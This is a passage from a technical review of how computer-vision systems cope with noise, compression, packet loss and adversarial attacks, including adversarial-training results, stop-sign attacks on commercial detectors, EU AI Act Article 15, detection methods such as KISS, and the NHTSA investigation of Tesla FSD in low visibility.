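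The proof uses straight-line distance and assumes every direction is equally likely. It also assumes that the decision boundaries, the surfaces where the model's answer changes from one class to another, are smooth and nearly flat. The result holds with high probability but only up to constant factors, and the range of those factors is wide for a single random direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, the bounds that hold with 90% probability are about 0.31√d and 33√d. For the 224 by 224 image, these are roughly 120 and 12,800, so the figure of 388 gives only the order of magnitude.

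Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen directions out of d. This attacker needs a change √(d ÷ m) times the smallest possible one, which is only ten times larger when m is a hundredth of d. In tests on four networks, the average change needed was within 10% of the prediction. In a related demonstration, faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" spread across an image made a network classify it as "pineapple".

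The evidence is weaker for a single random direction, the case closest to sensor noise. The measurements went no lower than a hundredth of the directions, and the paper illustrates the single-direction case with one photograph. Its rough check of flatness supported the theory for a thousandth of the directions. For a single direction in a 224 by 224 image, the theory would require boundaries at least 150 times flatter.

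*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding noise and noise that affects several pixels together. Blur, video compression and packet loss change pixels in patterns that depend on the image, so the figure of 388 does not apply directly to them.

Having many pixels does not by itself protect a model from noise. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a network that scored 92.0% on clean images and 87.3% after small random changes. With an added rule that gives a random label to any image that looks statistically unlikely, accuracy would be about 90.6% on clean images but about 11.0% on the randomly changed ones. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) adds that natural images may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. If a fault moved images only within those dimensions, the ratio would probably be smaller.

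### The same errors under noise and attack

The square-root argument makes noise and attacks look like separate problems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both expose the same errors. For a linear model, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

distance = z × σ

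Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value, and z depends on the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noisy images are much farther away. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. A model that fails on 1% of these copies must therefore also fail on an image 24 times closer to the original. The geometry is the same as in the square-root argument, but it means that even rare failures under noise indicate vulnerability to attacks.

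Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several of them, and the results for most images were close to the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies were labeled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. So a noise test for one wrong label can greatly overestimate how much an attacker has to change the image.

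They also prove, without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary, that if the error rate under noise is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within z × σ of an error. This proof covers only noisy images. For clean images, the argument depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

If Ford and colleagues are right, testing a defence on noisy images can show that it only appears to work. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, had left errors in place but made them harder for the usual searches to find. Ford and colleagues found that none of these defences that they tested improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

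*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) warns against assuming that a model is safe because it passes a noise test. In images with many pixels, random noise may almost never cause an error that a deliberate search finds easily. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose the nearest error is 0.5 away, or five standard deviations. A linear model would then fail on about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, so a test with 10,000 copies would almost certainly find no errors. Yet an attacker could cause an error with a change one-eleventh the size of the noise. The paper also reports that training on random noise reduced accuracy considerably, which seemed to outweigh any small gain in security.

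*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) disagrees more directly, concluding from experiments that robustness to attacks and robustness to common faults are independent. The faults they consider include rotation, shifts of the image and loss of contrast, whereas the formula above covers only Gaussian noise, so part of the disagreement is about which faults to count. Ford and colleagues found an exception even for noise. Training a handwritten-digit network on adversarial examples made it more robust to small chosen changes but not to noise. They attribute this to a boundary that was not close to flat.

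### Training against one kind of change

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the training images and teaches the network the correct answers for the altered versions. Amerehi and Healy applied it to a ResNet-50 and tested the trained network on clean images, on the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C, and under a 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 3% of its range.

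| Training | Error on clean images | Average error on ImageNet-C | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 58.06% | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 71.41% | 70.32% |
| Adversarial, with extra labels | 26.70% | 66.43% | 32.70% |

The extra labels tell the network during training how an image has been altered. Both kinds of adversarial training reduced errors under attack but raised them on corrupted images. Most of that increase reflects a general loss of accuracy. Corruption added 39.2 points to the error of the network with standard adversarial training, only two more than the 37.2 points it added to the ordinary network's error.

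Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It helped more than training on random noise did when images were blurred, but less when they were noisy. At the most severe loss of contrast, however, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. The two experiments differ in image size, network and training, so it is unclear why average accuracy rose in one and fell in the other.

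Training on random noise also had mixed effects. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in the same 2019 study.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Lower contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
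| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |

Noise training also made models moderately more robust to attacks. But much of its benefit against noise disappeared when the noisy images were compressed as JPEGs. On the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, the noise-trained network scored 40.3% under Gaussian noise and the ordinary one 36.6%, an advantage of 3.7 points, compared with 27.2 without compression. At the highest severity, compression reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference in the images. Developers should therefore include both noise and compression in training and testing.

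More recent results also show that the benefit depends on the type of damage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) retrained image classifiers on either blurred or noisy images. Each classifier improved on the type of damage it had seen, but training on blur barely changed accuracy under noise, and vice versa. The paper calls this adversarial training, although the blur and noise were ordinary corruptions, not changes selected to fool the classifier.

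*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a broader kind of training on degraded images, which varies sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour to imitate how human vision develops. The resulting networks withstood attacks much better than ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks performed well against attacks similar to those used in their training, but did worse than the new networks when the attacker had no access to the model's internals. Adversarial training also took 4.62 times as much computing time as the new method.

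Good results on ordinary corruptions do not guarantee similar results under attack. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the image classifier ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean performance under common corruptions, but 23% under the FGSM attack and 18% under the PGD attack. Another model, ABMIL, kept 96%, 31% and 30% in the same tests, partly because its clean performance was lower on most of the image sets. Developers therefore need to test for faults and attacks separately.

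### Crafted images of stop signs

Attackers often can't inspect the model they want to fool. To test this situation, Chuprov and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks on open detectors, then sent the altered images to two commercial services, Google Vision AI and Amazon Rekognition. The table shows the share of 101 stop-sign images in which each service found the sign. The attacks differed in the number of search steps, the size of each step and whether they used a mask.

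| Images | Google Vision AI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 67.3% |
| 30 small steps, with a mask | 20.8% | 31.7% |
| 30 slightly larger steps | 31.7% | 49.5% |
| 30 still larger steps | 58% | 71.3% |
| 5 large steps | 57% | 66.3% |

The masked attack caused Google's service to miss about four-fifths of the signs it had found in the original images, and Rekognition to miss about half. The signs Google's service did find in the attacked images had an average confidence of 85.9, almost the same as the 87.8 on the originals, so an operator who watched only the confidence of reported signs would have noticed little.

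Chuprov and colleagues conclude that an attacker must distort an image heavily to do serious harm, but can do substantial and unpredictable damage by attacking the network, without any knowledge of the model. They imply that network attacks are more harmful, but their experiments do not establish this.

For still images, the crafted images were tested on the commercial services and the images damaged by packet loss on YOLOv3. At 5% packet loss, YOLOv3 lost 64% of its average precision for stop signs, while the masked attack reduced Google's detection rate by 79%. These scores measure different things, so they don't prove that either type of attack is worse, and they don't support the claim that packet loss does more harm.

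For video, the same model, YOLOv8n, processed both kinds of data. The researchers added plain Gaussian noise and counted it as the adversarial attack. Adding noise on purpose is deliberate manipulation, but it does not produce adversarial examples, because nobody searches for changes that would make the model fail. The table gives the average number of detections per video.

| Condition | Detections per video | Change |
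|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,219 | none |
| Flood causing 1.6% packet loss | 2,618 | −19% |
| Flood causing 3.28% packet loss | 1,281 | −60% |
| Added noise | 750 | −77% |
| Flood causing 16.86% packet loss | 80 | −98% |

Even plain noise caused a larger drop in detections than two of the three floods, though weaker noise or a stronger flood could reverse the order. The paper reports that noise lowered performance by about 30%, which does not match the drop in detections.

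A fair test would apply packet loss and crafted changes to the same images, use the same model and scoring method, and vary the strength of both the loss and the changes. Existing results do show that flooding a network with traffic can be very harmful.

### Attacks that look like faults

An attacker can cause packet loss by flooding a link, jamming a radio signal or taking over a router and making it discard packets. The resulting image damage is the same as that from an accidental fault with the same pattern of losses. Someone examining a video with 1.6% packet loss cannot tell from the damage whether the extra traffic came from an attacker or from a popular football match. The cause of a delay is just as unclear, as the overload attack in *Denial of Deadline* illustrates.

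Such attacks fall between the average case and the worst case. A flood lets the attacker decide when losses occur and roughly how many there are, but not which pixels change or how. The relevant quantity is therefore

mixed-case loss = the greatest average-case loss under any pattern of faults that the attacker can cause

An operator could estimate how far an attacker could reduce accuracy by measuring it at each loss rate the attacker could plausibly produce and taking the lowest result. Ordinary fault tests are useful for this if they cover conditions more severe than those in normal operation.

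An attacker with more control over the network can come closer to causing the worst case. In the earlier example of a video with 188 packets per second, 43 of them in a keyframe, random loss of one packet in 188 leaves about 55% of frames undamaged on average. An attacker who can recognise keyframes could remove the first packet of each one. Every frame would then depend on a damaged keyframe, but the average loss rate would be the same, so a network monitor that reports only that rate would show no difference.

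Software that tries to sort attacks by type therefore needs information from the network as well as the images. Even that may not show whether an attack occurred, because a faulty program can also flood a link with traffic.

### Frequency, visibility, shared failures and fixes

Chuprov and colleagues describe attacks as relatively infrequent, with systems running normally most of the time. Faults can therefore cause more errors in total than attacks, even if each fault is mild. A fault that ruins 1% of frames throughout a year ruins as many frames as an attack that ruins every frame for 3.65 days. But an attacker can strike when a missed sign is most dangerous, so the number of damaged frames does not measure the risk.

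Accidental degradation and deliberate manipulation can each be obvious or hard to see, so visibility does not reliably tell them apart. Strong noise and packet loss are often obvious, but the ImageNet-C results show that JPEG compression people barely notice can also cause large losses in accuracy. Researchers usually require an adversarial example to look almost the same as the original, although the crafted stop signs could be visibly distorted.

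A deliberate change can also leave traces outside the image. Noise is hard to compress, and in Chuprov and colleagues' video test, the network monitor recorded about 20 times as many packets for the noisy videos as for the originals. An operator could notice this increase in traffic without watching the video, unless the camera's encoder held the bitrate constant by compressing the noisy video more strongly.

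A backup device is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the main one. If two cameras each miss a sign 1% of the time because of independent noise, both miss it only 0.01% of the time. This calculation does not hold when the cameras share a cause of error, such as the same encoder setting, network link or faulty software update. An attacker can create a shared cause deliberately, because an altered image that fools one copy of a model will generally fool every other copy that receives it.

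Using different models may help, but the results for the two commercial services suggest that it offers only partial protection. The two recipes with larger steps, 30 and five, lowered Google's detection rate by more than 40 points but left Rekognition's almost unchanged or slightly higher. The masked recipe harmed both services, even though the attackers had tuned their methods on other detectors.

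An attacker can also respond to a repair by looking for a way around it. After an operator raises the bitrate or replaces a bad cable, accidental degradation may return if traffic or weather changes, but not in response to the repair. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that hundreds of papers had proposed defences against attacks since 2014, but that they knew of only one, adversarial training, whose results outsiders had confirmed. Models trained this way remained vulnerable to changes slightly larger than those used in training.

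Extra network capacity has a similar limit. In Chuprov and colleagues' experiment, about 5% more hostile traffic raised packet loss from 1.6% to 16.86%. A small increase in capacity would solve the problem if congestion were stable, but an attacker with spare bandwidth could cancel out the increase by sending more traffic. Operators therefore need to test a defense against an attacker who knows about it.

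### Faults and attacks in Article 15

European law also treats the two causes separately. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Packet loss from an overloaded network and noise from a hot sensor would fall under this paragraph.

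Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and manipulated training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output.

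A flood on a public mobile network is harder to classify. An unauthorised person causes it, which suggests that paragraph 5 applies, but the weakness may be in the network rather than in the AI system. The resulting packet loss is still a fault in the system's environment, so a developer has good reason to prepare for it under paragraph 4 as well.

Article 15 sets no numerical limits for either kind of failure. It requires developers to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to state accuracy in the instructions for use, and it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It does not specify whether developers should report average-case or worst-case results.

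These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

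Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to many vehicles and machines. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on motor vehicles and, since the amendment, machinery. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the laws for each of these sectors, so a car that reads stop signs would have to meet the rules in vehicle law.

The requirements apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

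The amendment also makes the distinction between faults and attacks matter more in practice. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This does not cover the requirements on accuracy and resilience to faults, so a developer would still have to show that the system copes with noisy, incomplete or late data.

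## Detecting degraded input and finding its cause

An operator has to notice a problem before they can repair a bad link or block an attacker. The warning can come from the model's confidence, a check of the image, or measurements of other parts of the system, such as the network.

### Confidence on damaged video

When Zatsarenko and colleagues sent road videos over a network that lost 0.2% of packets, they recorded Rekognition's confidence as well as its accuracy.

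| Object | Receiver buffer | Drop in accuracy | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 512 bytes | almost 30% | 8% |
| Traffic lights | 1,024 bytes | 20% | 6% |
| Road signs | 512 bytes | more than 30% | 20% |
| Road signs | 1,024 bytes | more than 20% | 15% |

They conclude that confidence is more robust to data loss than accuracy. This is a drawback, because a useful confidence score should fall when accuracy falls. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on undamaged video, with an average confidence of 90%. If accuracy then falls by a relative 30% and confidence by a relative 8%, the model is right 63% of the time with an average confidence of about 83%. The model is now overconfident, and an application that relies on its scores will accept too many wrong answers.

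The comparison is rough because average confidence depends on how the evaluator treats missed objects. When Chuprov and colleagues tested Google Vision AI on crafted stop-sign images, its average confidence under the most harmful attack was 85.9 for the signs it found, but 17.9 when every missed sign counted as zero. Zatsarenko and colleagues do not say which average they used. An operator can calculate only the average for detected signs, because a missed sign has no score.

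The flooding experiment by Chuprov and colleagues shows how little the confidence of the remaining detections may reveal.

| Condition | Detections per video | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,219 | 0.55 |
| 1.6% packet loss | 2,618 | 0.52 |
| 3.28% packet loss | 1,281 | 0.48 |
| 16.86% packet loss | 80 | 0.37 |

At 3.28% loss, the detector returned 60% fewer objects, but its average confidence was only 13% lower. Even without an attack, average confidence typically differed by about 0.05 between videos, so nobody could recognise a drop of 0.03 in a single video. The number of detections is a more sensitive warning sign, but it also falls when there are fewer objects on the street.

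### BENCH-C: how damage shifts a model's probabilities

A vision-language model that answers a multiple-choice question gives a probability to every option. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C to measure how damaged images change these probabilities. They began with 4,000 questions from six existing collections and kept 849, favouring questions on which three small models changed their answers as the damage became more severe. They then tested 13 other models on the clean images and on images with 19 types of corruption at five levels.

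For each answer they calculate the mismatch between confidence and correctness:

mismatch = |r − p|

Here p is the probability of the chosen option, and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They also calculate how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the K options:

spread = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

The spread is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and its first choice is wrong. After the image is blurred, the same wrong option has 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the mismatch has risen from 0.40 to 0.85 and the spread has fallen from 0.92 to 0.42.

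The Robustness Alignment Score is the fall in mismatch, minus a penalty if the model has become both more mistaken and more certain. The penalty is the rise in mismatch times the fall in spread, so the example scores −0.45 − 0.45 × 0.50, or about −0.67. A similar penalty applies when the mismatch falls but the model becomes less certain. If the answer and its probabilities don't change, the score is zero.

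| Answer on the clean image | Answer on the damaged image | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Image damage lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average but also turned about a tenth of the wrong answers into right ones. Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption sometimes raised overall accuracy. In one example, DeepSeek-VL2-Small answered a question wrongly with the clean image but correctly after a brightness change or simulated lens splashes. Defocus blur left the answer wrong and made the model overconfident.

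Damage can produce such gains without making anything easier to see. Models are often less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so slight damage may change mostly wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and slight blur changes one right answer and six wrong ones. If two of the six change to the right option by chance, accuracy rises to 61%. Sui and colleagues also see the gains as a sign of instability, because stronger damage helped more of the wrong answers but did more harm to the right ones.

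In 22.6% of cases, the mismatch got worse while the probabilities became more concentrated. Most of these must be wrong answers given with more certainty, which a low-confidence alarm would miss. In another 28.4%, the mismatch got worse and the probabilities became more spread out, so the alarm might have caught them.

These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Sui and colleagues chose questions for their sensitivity to damage. Their score can't serve as an alarm in a working system either, since calculating it requires both the clean image and the right answer. It also adds little when choosing between models, because each of the 13 models ranks within two places of where it would rank by lost accuracy.

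One of their methods could help operators of commercial models whose probabilities are not available. They asked Qwen3-VL-Plus the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and used how often it chose each option to estimate that option's probability. The average score was −0.036, compared with −0.037 using the model's actual probabilities. The comparison covered only 100 questions and one type of corruption, and repeating questions takes extra time and money.

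### Checks on the image itself

Software can also inspect the input without relying on the model's answer. The simplest check is a checksum of the whole file, which changes if even one bit changes. Chang and Fu compared the checksums of videos before and after streaming, and every video that arrived failed the check. Videos sent over the wired link within India failed too, though one model's accuracy on the short HMDB51 clips sent that way was 64.2%, almost the same as the 64.8% on the originals. Streaming can change a file's frame rate, encoding settings or container format without visibly damaging the video.

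Packet checksums and packet numbers avoid this problem because they cover the data as sent. A receiver can use them to count the missing packets, but not to tell whether the missing part contained a stop sign.

#### Quality scores for machine viewers

Image-quality scores usually estimate how good a picture looks to a person. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues, 2024) compared almost 40 existing scores with how well detectors performed on compressed images. The rank correlations were only about 0.2–0.3, too low for the scores to predict which images a detector would handle well.

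They therefore trained a small network to predict how much compression harms a detector. The network compares an object cut out of the original image with the same object after compression, and estimates how far the IoU of the detector's box will fall. If the IoU is 0.9 on the original and 0.6 after compression, the correct prediction is 0.3. The predictions' rank correlation with the actual fall reached 0.89 for general objects, 0.82 for faces and 0.81 for licence plates. An earlier version that predicted the IoU itself reached only 0.5–0.6, because the IoU also depends on how hard the object was to detect in the original image.

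This score needs the original image, so a camera can use it to choose compression settings, but a server can't use it to check the images it receives. It also transfers poorly to other detectors, because the same compression harms different detectors in different places. An operator who replaces the detector would probably have to retrain the score.

*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) covers a wider range of models and degradation. Its database contains 2.5 million samples with ten types of degradation at five strengths, and its quality labels come from the responses of 75 vision models. A score based on many models should depend less on any one detector, but it may predict a particular detector's behaviour less precisely.

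#### Filters for unusual input

A filter for unusual input tries to recognise images or videos that differ from those the model knows. Chang and Fu tested a method called ODIN, which calculates

score = exp(f_top ÷ T) ÷ [exp(f₁ ÷ T) + … + exp(f_C ÷ T)]

where f₁ to f_C are the model's raw scores for the C classes, f_top is the highest of them, and T is 1,000. Dividing by such a large number makes all classes almost equally likely. The small difference that remains depends mainly on how far the top raw score lies above the average. The filter discards a video if this difference is too small.

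A threshold meant to discard 5% of clean videos discarded 168 of 1,530, or 11.0%. The table shows a model's accuracy on HMDB51 before and after filtering.

| Link | Accuracy on all videos | Accuracy on the videos kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 43.3% | 52.1% |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 43.7% | 60.4% |
| Within India, wired | 64.2% | 67.0% |
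| Clean videos | 64.8% | 68.8% |

Chang and Fu did not use the filter or the file checksums for their main results, because both often discarded clean videos. Whether discarding a clean video counts as a false alarm depends on the filter's purpose. From the table, the model would have answered about 54 of the 168 discarded clean videos correctly, or 32%, which is half its usual accuracy. The filter was therefore fairly good at finding videos that the model would get wrong, but worse at finding network damage.

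The threshold may also have been too strict. Chang and Fu set it using a different split of HMDB51, which may have included videos the model had trained on. Models tend to give higher scores to videos they have trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would reject too many new videos. In support of this explanation, the filter ranked reference videos above other clean videos 66% of the time, whereas two comparable sets of clean videos should give about 50%.

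### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if damage is rare. Suppose a camera sends 100,000 images a day and 1% of them are damaged. A check that catches 90% of damaged images and wrongly flags 11% of clean ones raises 900 true alarms and 10,890 false ones. Only 7.6% of its alarms are true. In general,

share of true alarms = b × h ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × w]

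where b is the share of images that are damaged (the base rate), h the share of damaged images that the check catches, and w the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. The table keeps h at 90%.

| Damaged images | True alarms if w is 11% | True alarms if w is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.6% | 48% |
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

The same check can therefore work well during a network failure and be almost useless on an ordinary day. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms to about 0.13% of cases if errors were independent (0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11). In practice the reduction is smaller, because neighbouring video frames look alike and tend to cause the same error.

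Chuprov and colleagues encountered the base-rate problem in one test of KISS, their attack-detection system. They sent the model 663 traffic-sign images, ten with adversarial noise, and used drops in its confidence to detect the attacks. KISS flagged all ten, but also 98 other images, so only 9.3% of its alarms were correct. They report an accuracy of 85.2% and describe the rate of false alarms as relatively low, but a system that never raised an alarm would have been 98.5% accurate on these images.

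### A strict quality check in Thai clinics

False alarms cause problems even when the check works as intended. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and the system searched the pictures for damage that can lead to blindness. To reduce the risk of a wrong result, it rejected pictures below a certain quality.

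In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses had to photograph many patients quickly, often in rooms they could not darken enough. Clinics referred patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, so a patient with healthy eyes could spend another day travelling and waiting. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system ran on a remote server.

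Screening normally covers both eyes. If rejections were independent, about 38% of patients would have at least one rejected image. The real share is probably lower, since a badly lit room tends to degrade both images.

The rejection rate alone doesn't show that the threshold was too strict, because the model might have misclassified many of the rejected images. To find a better threshold, the developers would need to compare specialists' grades of those images with the model's outputs. They could then weigh the errors each threshold prevents against the unnecessary trips it causes.

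### Late warnings in reduced visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns the opposite problem, a check that may give too little warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must be ready to take over. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, so the software needs to detect when glare, fog or dust blocks their view of the road. These conditions are not equipment faults, but the software's task is the same as with a blurred or damaged image.

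The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2024). It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. In its summary of the new stage, the agency asks whether the system can "detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026).

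By then, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the investigation, one of them fatal. The investigation had grown to cover 3,203,754 vehicles, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports. In several of the crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, but it concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

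Such a warning is difficult because it has to come early. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 52 metres to stop. If the driver takes two seconds to respond to the alert, the car covers another 50 metres first. The alert therefore has to come at least 102 metres, or about four seconds, before the obstacle. In fog with a visibility of 60 metres, neither the driver nor the cameras can see the obstacle from that distance, so the software has to respond to the fog itself instead of waiting until it loses track of a car.

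A more sensitive alert would give drivers more time but would also cause more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore the alert. The nine crashes do not show how often the current system warns in time, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many warnings succeeded.

NHTSA continued its investigation with a letter on 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking Tesla for more information about FSD's "potential failure" to alert drivers in time. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), describes 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August, including one about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. No outcome had been reported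 by early December 2026.

### KISS: combining the model, the network and intrusion alerts

A warning that performance has fallen does not identify the cause. KISS (Knowledge Integration System Service) tries to find the cause by combining three kinds of information. It compares the model's output with normal performance, measures network conditions, and reads alerts from Snort, a widely used program that searches network traffic for patterns of known attacks.

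If performance falls while the network deteriorates and Snort raises many alerts, KISS reports an attack on the network. If performance falls without such signs, it reports a possible attack on the images. Its main measure of performance is

confidence ratio = average confidence in the received frame ÷ average confidence in the original frame

If the average confidence falls from 0.60 in the original frame to 0.45 in the damaged frame, the confidence ratio is 0.75. This ratio can mislead when the detector misses objects. Suppose it finds five objects in the original frame with an average confidence of 0.60, but only the two clearest ones in the damaged frame, with an average of 0.80. The confidence ratio rises to 1.33 although three objects are missing. KISS therefore also calculates a detection ratio, which is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 here, and a third measure that combines confidence with the number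 of detections.

Chuprov and colleagues treat a confidence or detection ratio below 0.99 or above 1.01 as a sign of an attack. A frame that arrives unchanged normally gives the same output as before, so both ratios are 1. These narrow limits flag almost any change in the output, including harmless changes from recompressing the video.

The table shows the confidence ratio for one of their 34 videos, together with the rate of Snort alerts in each full run.

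| Condition | Confidence ratio | Alerts per 100,000 packets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 by definition | 1.3 |
| Added noise | mostly 0.8–1.0 | 0.4 |
| Flood, 1.6% packet loss | 0.8–1.0 at first, much lower from about frame 180 | 3.1 |
| Flood, 3.28% packet loss | often below 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Flood, 16.86% packet loss | below 0.2 almost throughout | 3.1 |

The alert rates come from the paper's counts of alerts and packets, because the percentages it prints are about 100 times too high. The run without an attack produced only two alerts, too few for a reliable rate, but each flood attack produced more than 100.

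The number of alerts did not indicate how much damage a flood caused. Snort raised 107–123 alerts in each of seven floods, although packet loss ranged from 0.9% to 16.86%. Snort can therefore help identify a flood, but an operator still has to measure packet loss or model performance to judge the harm.

Chuprov and colleagues report that KISS classified all these attacks correctly, but they set the thresholds using the same 34 videos, so it could do worse on new ones. Missing frames also make comparison harder. At the highest loss rate, the average video shrank from 324 frames to 246, and if the software matched frames by number, it would have compared many of them with the wrong originals.

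The larger practical problem is that a server doesn't have the original frames. If it did, it could run the model on them instead. An operator could get around this by sending a short, known test video at regular intervals and comparing the model's output with a stored result. This would detect network damage that lasts for a while, but not a brief burst of damage between two tests or a fault in the camera.

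#### Ordinary congestion

Chuprov and colleagues write that KISS can use network measurements to distinguish technological causes from hostile ones, but they did not test this. Their runs with KISS covered normal operation, added noise and deliberate flooding. None included packet loss from ordinary congestion, a weak radio signal or faulty equipment. The results show that KISS can distinguish a flood from noisy images, which is easier because only the flood involves packet loss and many alerts.

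As a test of attacks on images, the added noise has a similar weakness because it was plain Gaussian noise. An overheating camera could produce the pattern that KISS interprets as an attack. The table lists what else could explain each pattern when performance falls.

| Network signs | KISS result | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Packet loss and many alerts | Attack on the network | Congestion that coincides with a harmless scan of the network |
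| No packet loss and few alerts | Attack on the images | Hot sensor, dirty lens or unusual scene |
| Packet loss and few alerts | Not tested | Congestion, weak signal or faulty cable |

The untested combination is probably the most common in ordinary operation. An attack could also cause it, since Snort searches network traffic and would not detect jamming of the radio signal.

A direct test would fill the same laboratory network with legitimate traffic, such as large file transfers or more cameras, until it again lost 1.6%, 3.28% and 16.86% of packets. If KISS still reported attacks, its alarms would be of little use on a busy network. If it didn't, the next test would use a flood that imitates legitimate traffic, because an attacker who knows about Snort would try to avoid triggering it.

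## Keeping accuracy when data quality falls

Some remedies for poor data address a single weakness. These include codecs designed for machines, MoS's mixture of video and text, resolution switching near traffic lights, the Recti-Q adapter, and retraining for a particular kind of camera. Other remedies apply to many systems. Developers can train the model on damaged data or repair images before detection. Operators can protect the data on the network, move part of the model to a server, or let the model adapt during use. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and none can recover information that never reaches the system.

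### Training on damaged data

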